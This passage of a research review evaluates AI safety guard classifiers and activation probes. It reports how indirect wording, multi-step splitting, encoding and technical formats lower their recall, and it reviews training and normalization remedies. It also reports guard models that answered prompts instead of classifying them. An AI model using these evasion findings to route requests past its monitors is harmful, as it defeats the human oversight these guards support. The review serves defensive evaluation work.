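| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every classifier did worst on indirect requests, which Gemma also answered most often. Llama Guard 3 would score well on a benchmark of blunt requests, but it caught only 4% of the indirect ones that mattered. gpt-oss-safeguard has the smallest gap between refused and answered requests, but even it caught 78% of the direct requests that were refused and only 39% of those that were answered. Its figures are also the noisiest, with between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changing from run to run. The paper gives its misses as 153 in one place and 162 in another.

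Karne sorted the indirect requests into eight categories of harm to check whether the guards miss more of the requests Gemma answers because those requests involve milder kinds of harm. In every category, the four guards taken together had higher recall on requests Gemma refused than on those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9. Differences between categories therefore can't explain the gap, though differences in severity within a category could still contribute.

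The classifiers do much worse at the thresholds that large providers use. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the level at which Anthropic usually calibrates its own system on WildChat, Qwen3Guard missed all 344 softened requests and WildGuard missed 298. WildGuard missed 39 at a rate of 10%, but flagging a tenth of harmless traffic would be too much for most products. When Karne set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on a different collection of ordinary chats, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258.

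### Why probes and combinations helped so little

Indirect wording weakened both Gemma's harm signal and its refusal signal, unlike the jailbreaks that weaken only the refusal signal. The probes and Latent Guard read Gemma's activations, so the weaker harm signal made it hard for them to catch harmful requests that Gemma failed to refuse. Karne measured the harm signal in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. It averaged 3.1 for indirect requests that Gemma refused and 1.2 for those it answered, while Latent Guard flags a prompt at about 2.1. Across the 344 softened requests, the signal fell by an average of 3.8 between the blunt version and the one Gemma answered.

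Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models and other kinds of rewording, including technical terms, persuasion and jailbreak-style framing. They set each detector to flag the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, about 4.5% for a typical model. At that rate, the typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23%, and a linear probe with 2,000 training examples per class caught about 31%. A simple classifier trained on the same examples, using their text instead of the model's activations, caught 33%.

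Latent Guard did better, catching 44%, when Mishra and colleagues read the activations just before the answer began. But at that point the score largely tracked whether the model was going to refuse, so it would be of little use for a request the model would readily answer.

Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard ranked in opposite order in the two studies. In Karne's test, Llama Guard 3 caught far fewer indirect requests than Latent Guard. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught about 40% of their harmful prompts, far more than Latent Guard did. The studies used different rewordings and set the detection thresholds with different harmless prompts, which were ordinary chats in one and deliberately misleading prompts in the other. A ranking of classifiers on one kind of rewording may not hold for another.

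Classifiers are often combined to make up for their individual weaknesses, but each one adds its own false positives. With each classifier set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 softened requests but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne limited the pair to 1% false positives in total, it missed 163, slightly more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. All seven classifiers together missed 184. Averaging the scores of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard reduced the misses to 133, but averaging beat the best single classifier for only one of the 21 possible pairs.

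Karne attributes this to shared blind spots. His own figures suggest that the limit on false positives matters more. If two classifiers miss a and b of the 344 requests and their misses are independent, the pair should miss

344 × (a / 344) × (b / 344).

At the stricter thresholds that the 1% limit requires, this gives 149 requests for the best pair, compared with the 163 observed. No pair exceeded its prediction by more than 23 requests. So even classifiers with independent misses would barely have beaten the best single classifier, because two classifiers that share the limit must each use a stricter threshold.

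### Making a request look blunt from the inside

Guards' flag rates change when indirect wording is made blunt, but rewording a request also changes it in many small ways. Karne therefore tried to change a request's apparent explicitness without changing its text. Using half of the requests, he computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for the blunt and indirect versions. He then added this difference to the guard's activations while it processed indirect requests from the other half, using only those that Gemma had answered.

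The table gives the share of these requests that Qwen3Guard flagged. A push of 1 equals the average distance between an indirect request and its blunt version.

| Size of push | Explicitness | Explicitness, harm direction removed | Explicitness learned from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
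| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the flags don't come from disturbing the guard in general. For the third column, Karne removed the part of the push along the guard's own harm direction. The harm reading then hardly moved, yet a full push still raised the flag rate to 85%. Perhaps the most telling push is the one in the fourth column, which he computed from 450 harmless chat requests written at the same three levels. It carries information about bluntness but comes from no harmful content. It still turned the verdict to "unsafe" for 96% of the requests it was applied to, which should not happen if Qwen3Guard judged only what a request seeks.

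This is good evidence, but not proof, that the guard treats explicitness as a sign of harm. The push from harmless text also raised the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, so explicitness and harm overlap in its activations. Karne acknowledges that removing one direction doesn't remove everything the guard encodes about harm, and he steered only one guard.

He also reports the effect only on harmful requests. Bluntness alone can't be enough to trigger a flag, because Qwen3Guard flags about 1% of ordinary chat prompts at this threshold and many ordinary prompts are direct. More likely, the guard's output depends on both how plain the wording is and how sensitive the subject is. Applying the same push to harmless requests, some on sensitive subjects and some not, would test this.

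Chat models also wrongly refuse harmless requests because of a single word. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless prompts that models had refused and replaced one alarming word in each with a neutral synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed the rate by at most 2 points.

### What each set of training data taught the guard

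Karne then tried to remove Qwen3Guard's dependence on wording by fine-tuning it on 450 of the harmful requests. He tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered the indirect versions of 105 of these. After each round of training, he reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts.

In the table, "three wordings" means the indirect, direct and blunt versions of each request. "Alarming word" refers to XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain a dangerous-sounding word, like how to kill the lights. The last column is the average recall on 24 harmful test sets from other sources.

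| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, alarming word | Recall, other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
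| Harmful and harmless in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 1.6% or 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless in three wordings, plus alarming harmless requests and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on the harmful requests in their original wording helped somewhat, but the guard learned to treat alarming words as a sign of harm, since none of the harmless training prompts contained them. Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests raised recall to 98%. However, the guard now flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because it had seen deliberately indirect wording only in harmful examples. Writing the harmless examples in all three wordings as well reduced that rate to 1.1%, with recall at 89%.

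The remaining problem was the alarming words. The standard remedy is to add hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench. Many of these approach a sensitive subject indirectly, as persuasive harmful requests also do. Because they were all labeled "safe", the guard learned to treat that style as safe whatever the request was for. When the harmful examples kept their original wording, the training data contained no counterexamples. Recall on answered indirect requests fell to 4%, and the guard caught none of the harmful requests in the persuasion tests.

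The damage was harder to see when the guard had trained on both harmful and harmless requests in three wordings. Recall on the held-out requests stayed at about 90%, so a developer who tested only on requests like the training data would have noticed nothing. But recall on the persuasion tests fell from 36% to 3.5%, below the original guard's 8%, and the average over the 24 outside sets dropped back to where it had started. In return, false positives on alarming words fell by only about one percentage point. (The paper gives two slightly different false-positive rates for indirect wording in this case, hence the two figures in the table.)

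Karne's more careful version worked better. He wrote harmless requests with alarming words at all three levels, so that neither the words nor the style pointed to one label. He also added a penalty for changing the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. These changes roughly halved the false positives on alarming words, to 4.8%, but recall on the persuasion tests fell from 36% to 23%. The lesson seems to be that any style that appears under only one label can become a shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies this principle to a guard model by putting the same framings around harmful and harmless training examples.

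The pattern also appeared in Llama Guard 3, but with more false alarms. After training on both kinds of request in three wordings, the guard's recall on answered indirect requests rose from 5% to 91%, but it then flagged 30% of the harmless questions with alarming words. The more careful version reduced that to 13%.

The increase from 24% to 89% on Qwen3Guard is real but overstated, because the test requests came from the same three collections as the training requests and the same model reworded both. On the outside sets, the gain was 11 percentage points. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall on the answered indirect requests rose from 0% to 47%.

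The published false-positive rates also omit indirect questions about dangerous subjects from people with good reasons to ask. They cover only ordinary chat requests in indirect wording and plain questions with alarming words. A toxicologist or a crime novelist may write much like someone hiding a harmful aim. The prompt alone isn't always enough for a filter to distinguish them, and a lower score for an indirect request than for a blunt one may be correct. Some of what Karne counts as failure could therefore be unavoidable at any acceptable false-positive rate.

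### How far this carries over to jargon

Karne did not test jargon as such, and academic language can be explicit and obscure at once. A common cold shows the difference:

| | Everyday words | Specialist words |
|---|---|---|
| Aim stated | "How do I treat a cold?" | "How is acute viral nasopharyngitis treated?" |
| Aim implied | "What do people do when their nose won't stop running?" | "What usually happens in patients with persistent rhinorrhea?" |

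The study mostly compares the two rows, but rewriting a request in jargon moves it from the left column to the right. A guard that relied only on explicitness would give both questions in the top row the same score, while one that relied on familiar vocabulary would miss the question on the right, even though its aim is explicit.

The results give some reason to expect that plain jargon is less of a problem than indirect wording, at least for guards that recognize the terms. The guards flagged 74–89% of direct requests, which name the act in neutral language. The rate fell steeply only when the wording stopped naming the act. A specialist term does name it, so a guard that recognizes the term might flag the request about as often as a direct one. If a small guard has never learned the term, the term itself hides the request, as a SMILES string does.

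Mishra and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Latent Guard's AUROC fell by 0.08 on a group of surface rewordings that included technical terms, and by 0.02 after training on 2,000 examples per class. Persuasive framing lowered AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model, and more training data didn't remove the loss. But the surface group also contains slang, dialect, misspellings and questions, so technical terms alone could have lowered AUROC by more than the group's average. Karne's outside tests also include a set with technical terms, but the paper doesn't report its results separately.

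Real academic prose often both replaces everyday words with specialist ones and describes what researchers have observed instead of stating what the writer wants to do. To separate these effects, an experiment could test each request in all four forms in the table, with harmless requests on the same subjects as controls. If recall fell only in the bottom row, Karne's training method should carry over to academic language with little change. If it also fell in the top-right cell, the guard would also need training on the vocabulary.

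## How guard models score on code, split tasks and encoded text

Few of the attack experiments checked whether a separate guard model would have flagged the requests. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested guards directly on requests for bad code, tasks split into steps and encoded text, and many guards missed most of the harmful items. A guard may have scored low because it couldn't read the format, because the harm wasn't visible in the text it received, or because its developers never trained it to treat that kind of request as harmful.

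### Requests for insecure or biased code

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on items from eight domains, including finance, education and code generation. They extracted rules from over 150 published policies, used language models with weak safety training to write items that broke each rule, and generated harmless counterparts on the same topics. The rules for code draw on OpenAI's usage policy and on industry lists of common software weaknesses. They cover insecure programs, such as a bakery's website that stores customers' passwords unencrypted, and biased ones, such as a program that ranks job applicants by age.

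This domain tests harmful code as a product, not code as presentation, because its items are statements, questions, instructions and conversations about programs.

The table compares the code domain with the cybersecurity domain, which covers malware, phishing and other attacks. F1 balances precision and recall.

| Guard | Recall, code | F1, code | Recall, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.0% | 51.0 | 86.2% |
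| Llama Guard 3 1B | 52.0% | 50.0 | 53.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.5% | 13.8 | 69.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.0% | 39.0 | 75.9% |
| WildGuard | 50.3% | 55.0 | 86.2% |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 56.1% | 63.5 | 80.8% |
| Granite Guardian 5B (IBM) | 50.9% | 64.0 | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 33.1% | 49.0 | 90.2% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.1% | 0.3 | 1.8% |

All 19 guards had lower recall on code than on cybersecurity. The best F1 on code was 64.0. About half of the items are harmless, so a filter that flagged everything would score higher, at 66.7.

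The main comparison leaves out false-positive rates. Because the set is balanced, a reader can estimate them from the other two figures, with F1 written as a fraction:

false-positive rate = 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall.

For Llama Guard 3 1B, this gives 2 × 0.52 / 0.50 − 1 − 0.52 = 0.56. The guard apparently flagged 56% of the harmless items and 52% of the harmful ones, which is no better than chance. The estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over risk categories, but it agrees with rates the paper reports directly for another domain, the personnel rules of five technology companies, where the same guard flagged 43–49% of harmless items and 43–48% of harmful ones. The 8B version caught only 7.5% of the harmful code items, but it probably flagged about 1% of the harmless ones.

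The smaller version had a higher average F1 across domains, 48.5 compared with 42.3, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that larger guards aren't always better. A coin toss would score 50 on this benchmark, so the comparison mostly shows that frequent flagging raises F1. Kang and colleagues also found that 12 of 14 guards had a higher F1 on code conversations than on single code requests, and they credit the extra context. That is plausible, but more flagging could also have contributed. On conversations about European data-protection rules, WildGuard caught 92% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 88% of the harmless ones.

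Guards with high recall on ordinary requests can still miss adversarial ones. When Kang and colleagues added adversarial text to code items that five leading guards had all flagged, the guards missed between 21% and 99% of them.

### Tasks split into steps

A split request can get past a guard model even when it is written in plain prose, because each piece looks harmless. For example, someone planning a surprise party might ask an assistant to check a friend's calendar, then to book a room, then to write to twelve people, and the plan is only apparent when the requests are read together.

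*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 harmful tasks of this kind for agents, language models that can open files and run commands. An automated judge counted between 20% and 90% of the runs as harmful, depending on the model and the agent software. The researchers also gave the task descriptions to four guards, starting with the first step and adding the others in order. The table shows the share of tasks each guard flagged.

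| Guard | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Every task is harmful, so the test gives no false-positive rates.

The low rates for the first step are mostly not a failure. If the first step of a harmful task looks exactly like ordinary work, a classifier will flag both at the same rate, so a guard that caught half of such steps would also block half of the honest requests that resemble them. Some first steps may have revealed more, since the judge classified 23–34% of one model's runs as harmful after the first step alone. But the judge was given the harmful objective and the agent's actions, while the guards were given only the request.

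The rates with all steps joined are harder to excuse because the guards received the whole description. Still, the harm in some tasks depends on files that the agent opens later, which the guards did not have.

With all steps joined, the three Qwen3Guard models scored within 1.3 percentage points of each other, although the largest has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their training data, not their capacity. If all three learned from similar examples, and few of those were multi-step tasks, extra parameters would not have helped much. Llama Guard 3 8B, which is the same size as the largest Qwen3Guard but was trained differently, caught 11 percentage points more. It doesn't simply flag more of everything, since it caught far fewer indirect requests than Qwen3Guard in Karne's experiments.

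Similar scores could have other causes. The task descriptions may omit information that any guard would need, which would limit models of all sizes equally. A flag rate also depends on the threshold, and without harmless tasks the test can't show whether the 8B model separates harmful from harmless work better than the 0.6B one. Eight billion parameters is still small, so a much larger guard might do better with the same data.

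A general reluctance to flag is a less likely cause of Qwen3Guard's misses. *Exstill* (2026), a vendor's comparison of its own guards with public ones, reports that two Qwen3Guard models flagged 73% and 82% of the thousand hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench. A competitor measured these rates, but they are far higher than the 15–17% of truly harmful tasks that Qwen3Guard flagged. Qwen3Guard probably responds to how alarming a prompt sounds, and the steps of a split task sound routine.

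A more direct test would be to fine-tune guards of each size on joined tasks, both harmful and harmless, and compare their recall at the same false-positive rate. Similar large gains at every size would support the training-data explanation.

### New prompts, and guards that answered them

Training data may also explain why some guards do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which put a harmful request in a professional setting. Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in its training data but acknowledges that he can't prove it.

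Accuracy overstates the drop for some guards because 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, and a guard that lets nearly everything through gets those 500 right. The published totals are enough to calculate recall on each set to within a few points. The second column includes harmless prompts on which a guard gave no readable verdict.

| Guard | Harmless prompts not passed | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
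|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 8.2% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 12.0% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 34.3% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 35.9% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.7% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's recall fell steeply. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it flagged about the same small share of harmful prompts in both sets.

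Young wrote the new prompts himself, so they may favor approaches he expected to work. Some labels are also debatable. One of the paper's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into handing over access), and a guard may well be right to let it through.

The mix of prompts also affects his comparison of model sizes. Llama Guard 3 1B was 59.9% accurate and the 8B version 48.4%, but 65% of the prompts are harmful, so accuracy favors a guard that flags a lot. Recall minus the false-positive rate doesn't depend on the mix, and it is about 22 points for the smaller guard and 19 for the larger. ShieldGemma's 2B version still beats its 9B version on this measure, by 39 points to 28.

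Two guards sometimes answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained content that the guard should have blocked. Young suggests that some prompts make the guard behave like the general language model it was built on. He found the cases by searching automatically for long, conversational outputs and checked only a sample by hand.

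The danger depends on the software around the guard. That software normally checks the guard's output for a verdict and doesn't show it to the user, so the user wouldn't see any harmful text in it. But if the software treats a missing verdict as "safe", the prompt reaches the main model.

Missing verdicts also affect the scores. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B flagged 50% of the harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, so it apparently gave no readable verdict on more than a third of them. A filter that also blocked every prompt without a verdict would have blocked about 87% of the harmful prompts, but also 34% of the harmless ones. The instructions around a prompt can matter too. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% across seven templates, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point.

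### Encoded text, and formats without a test

Text in a standard computer encoding is the closest thing to a technical format in these guard tests. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, the reasoning models write before answering, and final answers. Encoding lowered the guards' F1 more than any other disguise in the study at all three stages.

The drop on prompts is fairly good evidence that the guards had trouble reading the encoded text. The drop on answers is harder to interpret, because F1 depends on the share of items that are harmful. A guard with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 84 when half the answers are harmful and 59 when a tenth are. Models that misread encoded prompts would give fewer harmful answers, so F1 could fall even if the guard worked as well as before.

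Some test sets contain only attacks, so *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guard developer's comparison that includes 35 open guards, can report only recall on them. For some of their Russian data, the developers matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one from the same field, such as a prompt about drugs with one about pharmacology. Tests on encoded text also need harmless encoded prompts matched to the harmful ones.

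No known 2026 study tests separate guards on requests written as code, mathematics or chemical notation, though some may exist. Quan and colleagues tested guards only on English descriptions of proteins, and Shire and Kim's detectors targeted prompt injection rather than harm.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) also deals with prompt injection. Its specialized detectors with at least 4 billion parameters flagged none of 125 harmless prompts, including 50 difficult ones such as technical questions containing security terms. This is encouraging for programmers, but with so few prompts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.9%.

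### When the policy never covered the category

A guard learns what counts as harmful from the policy behind its training labels. If a benchmark follows a different policy, the guard can interpret a request correctly and still pass it. Its recall on the benchmark is

recall = c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₂,

where c is the share of the harmful items that the guard's own policy covers, r₁ is its recall on those items, and r₂ is its recall on the rest. With invented values of 40%, 90% and 2%, recall is 37%. A guard with a complete policy could get the same score because it reads the inputs badly, but it would need a different remedy.

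The low code scores in *POLY-GUARD* look like a policy mismatch, in which most guards were probably trained to catch malware but not badly built programs. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 7.5% of the code items and 70% of the cybersecurity items. Both categories concern software, so the technical subject alone can't explain the misses. GPT-4o caught 33% and 90%, and it can surely interpret a request for an insecure website. Requests for insecure code may also be subtler than requests for malware, so the mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation.

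A guard model's coverage can change from one version to the next. On Instagram's rules, Llama Guard's F1 for misinformation rose from 4.5 in the first version to 69.2 in the fourth. But its recall on code fell from 36% in the second version to 7.5% in the third version's 8B model. Upgrading a guard can therefore reduce protection in one category while the average score improves.

Giving the guard a clearer policy may help. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 models that decide whether a coding agent's action breaks a set of rules. It reports that stating the policy's boundaries explicitly improved detection and reduced false alarms. The researchers designed some of their wording comparisons after seeing earlier results, so the size of the gain needs to be confirmed on new data. The method works only for guards that can follow a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard,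 while a guard with fixed categories needs new training examples.

The bank of malicious-code prompts from Young and Moody includes 1,377 ordinary-looking developer requests, about 21% of the total, that never state a harmful aim. The harm arises when a model puts the address of a scam website into the program it writes. A prompt classifier couldn't catch these requests without also flagging ordinary programming, so it can realistically reach at most about 79% recall on the whole bank. An output classifier would have to catch the rest.

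The bank comes without guard scores, but during labeling, a service that hosted one of the five judges refused 123 of the 6,675 prompts (1.8%) under its content policy. Each prompt was sent inside a harmless request to label it, so this is weak evidence about how the service would handle the same prompts sent directly.

To separate a policy mismatch from a problem with the format, a developer can give a guard the same harmful request in both forms:

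| Plain request | Request in a technical format | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Missed | The guard can't read the format, or the format lowers the score below the threshold |
| Missed | Missed | The policy doesn't cover the category, or the threshold is too high |
| Missed | Flagged | The format itself raises the score |

Each pair also needs a harmless request in the same format as a control.

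## Training classifiers on technical formats and translating input before checking

If a classifier flags a harmful request in plain language but misses the same request in a technical format, its developer can train it on that format. Alternatively, the developer can use normalization, which translates the input into a standard form before the classifier checks it. Published results so far are stronger for training, but they don't show how well it works for any particular technical format.

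### From written rules to training examples

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built their classifiers from a constitution, a list of plain-English rules for what to block and what to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the rules on what to block cover obtaining, making and using the most tightly controlled substances. The rules on what to allow cover topics such as the chemistry of baking. They also cover harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to catch only requests about chemical weapons.

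A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals.

Next, the researchers change the form of these examples but keep the meaning. They translate and paraphrase them, vary the instructions around them and apply known jailbreak methods. "How do I descale a kettle?" might become "Comment détartrer une bouilloire ?" or "What removes limescale from a kettle?", and the label stays "harmless". The transformations that Sharma and colleagues name don't include code, mathematics or chemical notation, though they withhold some details for security. A developer could add code or SMILES to the training data at this step.

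They also tried automated red-teaming, in which a model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks. This improved the prototype, but they left it out of the later system because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels unreliable. Finally, they added a large pool of ordinary harmless text from contractors, not users.

Adding examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included the harmless pool. A classifier trained on difficult harmless questions can give them lower scores, so the developer can lower the threshold without blocking more harmless questions.

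### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The output classifier has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimizes

L = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here p_t is the estimated probability, after t tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes wrong estimates. It equals −ln(p_t) if the answer is harmful and −ln(1 − p_t) if it is harmless. Because the penalty applies at every token, the classifier learns to recognize harm early. L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the usual loss for predicting the next token and helps keep the classifier from overfitting to the labels.

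The estimate p_t mixes the classifier's score at the current token, q_t, with its highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω) × q_t + ω × max(q_1, …, q_t).

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose three successive tokens in a harmless answer get scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. At the start of training, the penalty at the third token uses that token's own score and is −ln(0.8), or 0.22. At the end, it uses the highest score so far, 0.7, and is −ln(0.3), or 1.20. Using the highest score matches how the system works in use, since it can't restore an answer it has cut off. Doing so from the beginning would make training unstable, because only one token would get any feedback.

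In a test, the system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attacks. In 1.2% of the attacks, the output classifier stopped the answer only after harmful content had appeared.

### Results on unfamiliar disguises

For the main automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The guarded system refused over 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The attempts used methods and transformations that were not among the transformations used in training. The researchers had removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the high refusal rate doesn't come from prompts too garbled to work.

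This is good evidence that a classifier can learn to handle disguises it hasn't seen. Recall generally rose as the researchers added more kinds of transformation, and larger input classifiers had a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar disguises. But all the attempts targeted the same ten questions, and the paper gives only an overall rate, with no breakdown by format. If 4% of the attempts had used chemical notation and all of those had got through, the overall rate could still have been 96%.

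In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained the model itself to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over from text to code. This was one reason they turned to classifiers, though the overall rate doesn't show whether classifiers generalize from text to code any better.

The output classifier did better on the unfamiliar disguises than on the familiar ones. It isn't given the prompt, so a strange prompt format doesn't hinder it if the answer is in prose. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that some unfamiliar attacks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

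Both classifiers also learn a rule for text they can't read. Under its instructions, the input classifier should flag anything completely unintelligible, as well as any attempt to teach the model a cipher, even if the content is harmless. This works reasonably well for ciphers, which few ordinary users need, but would work badly for SMILES, which chemists use every day. The rule also makes the 95% figure harder to interpret. The main false-positive tests didn't include harmless requests in the same disguises, so the classifiers may have caught some attacks because they looked odd rather than because they were harmful.

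The false-positive tests that the researchers did run show a large difference between everyday and advanced chemistry:

| Test | Blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers, or about 19 conversations |
| 1,000 chemistry-related user queries from WildChat | 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
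| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science test | 26.05% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the 26% to the classifier's lack of expertise. At the same recall, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions. If that explanation is right, the same lack of expertise may also cause classifiers to miss harmful requests written in chemical notation, since a classifier that can't interpret advanced chemistry can't tell harmless questions from harmful ones.

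The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The average conversation had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so nearly all of the added cost came from processing the input. A larger classifier would probably handle technical content better, but its cost would rise in proportion to its size.

### How many formats a guard has to see

Other developers also alter their training examples, though often only slightly. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes training a guard on text with typing errors, character noise, substituted letters, paraphrases and reordered sentences. This should make the guard less sensitive to small changes in prose, but the guard can't learn from it that CCO is chemical notation for ethanol.

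An experiment outside safety gives some idea of how varied a model's training data needs to be. *ALICE* (2025) trained a small model to solve ciphers that replace each letter of the alphabet with another. The researchers varied the number of different ciphers in the training data but kept the total number of examples the same. With 1,500 of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible ciphers, the model became highly accurate on ciphers it had never seen, but with 1,000 it did not. Its training error was low in both cases, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the failure.

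The variety of ciphers therefore mattered more than the number of examples, and a guard might also gain more from training on many formats than on many examples of one. But this finding may not carry over to guards, because the ciphers all follow the same principle and are much more alike than code and protein sequences are, and because decoding text is a different task from judging harm.

When broad training misses a format, a developer can add it later. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard with 1.7 billion parameters that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. Over the next three months, a monitoring system looked for threats the guard had missed. The developers selected six kinds, including requests disguised in mathematical symbols, and trained successive versions of the guard on them. This trains the guard on disguises that people actually use, but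 some requests get through before each update.

### Training a guard to account for the whole text

A guard can also miss a format because it relies on a few telling words. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed the training task to discourage this. Most guards read a text and predict the label. Their LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score for a text x is

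s = ln p(x given "unsafe") − ln p(x given "safe"),

and it flags the text if s is above 0. Training rewards the guard for separating the two labels and for predicting the hidden words well under the correct one, so every word contributes to what it learns.

Across six test sets, LLaDA-Guard's average F1 was 84.9, barely ahead of WildGuard's 84.8. Its lead was larger on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where it was right 88% of the time, compared with 77% for WildGuard and 80% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 was right on 95% of these prompts but had a lower average F1. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities were also more accurate on average, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

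These test sets consist mostly of ordinary prose, so they don't show whether the method helps with notation, and it may not. If the guard has seen almost no SMILES under either label, it will predict a SMILES string about equally badly under both, and the string will add almost nothing to s. The verdict would then depend on the surrounding words, as it does with other guards. Generative training could still help if the developer added labeled examples in the format. It also takes more computation, because by default the guard fills in six sets of hidden words, three under each label.

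### Classifiers that use the model's own representations

An activation probe avoids the need for a separate guard to learn every format, because the protected model has already processed the input. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for a layer of Llama 3.3 70B where a sentence has similar activations in any language. They measured this with

U = average cos(sentence, its translation) − average cos(sentence, translation of a different sentence).

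At a good layer, "The soup is hot" is much closer to its own French translation than to the French for "The train is late". U was highest in the middle layers of the model, and the researchers chose layer 57 of 81. They then trained a small classifier on that layer's activations, using 2,800 prompts in 37 of 73 languages. The 73 included 20 ciphers, eight of which were in the training set.

OmniGuard's accuracy was 86% across the 53 natural languages and 73% across the 20 ciphers. Most of the test prompts were harmful, which makes these figures less impressive. Another classifier in the comparison flagged almost nothing and scored about 14%, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 86%. That is the same as OmniGuard's result on natural languages and well above its result on ciphers.

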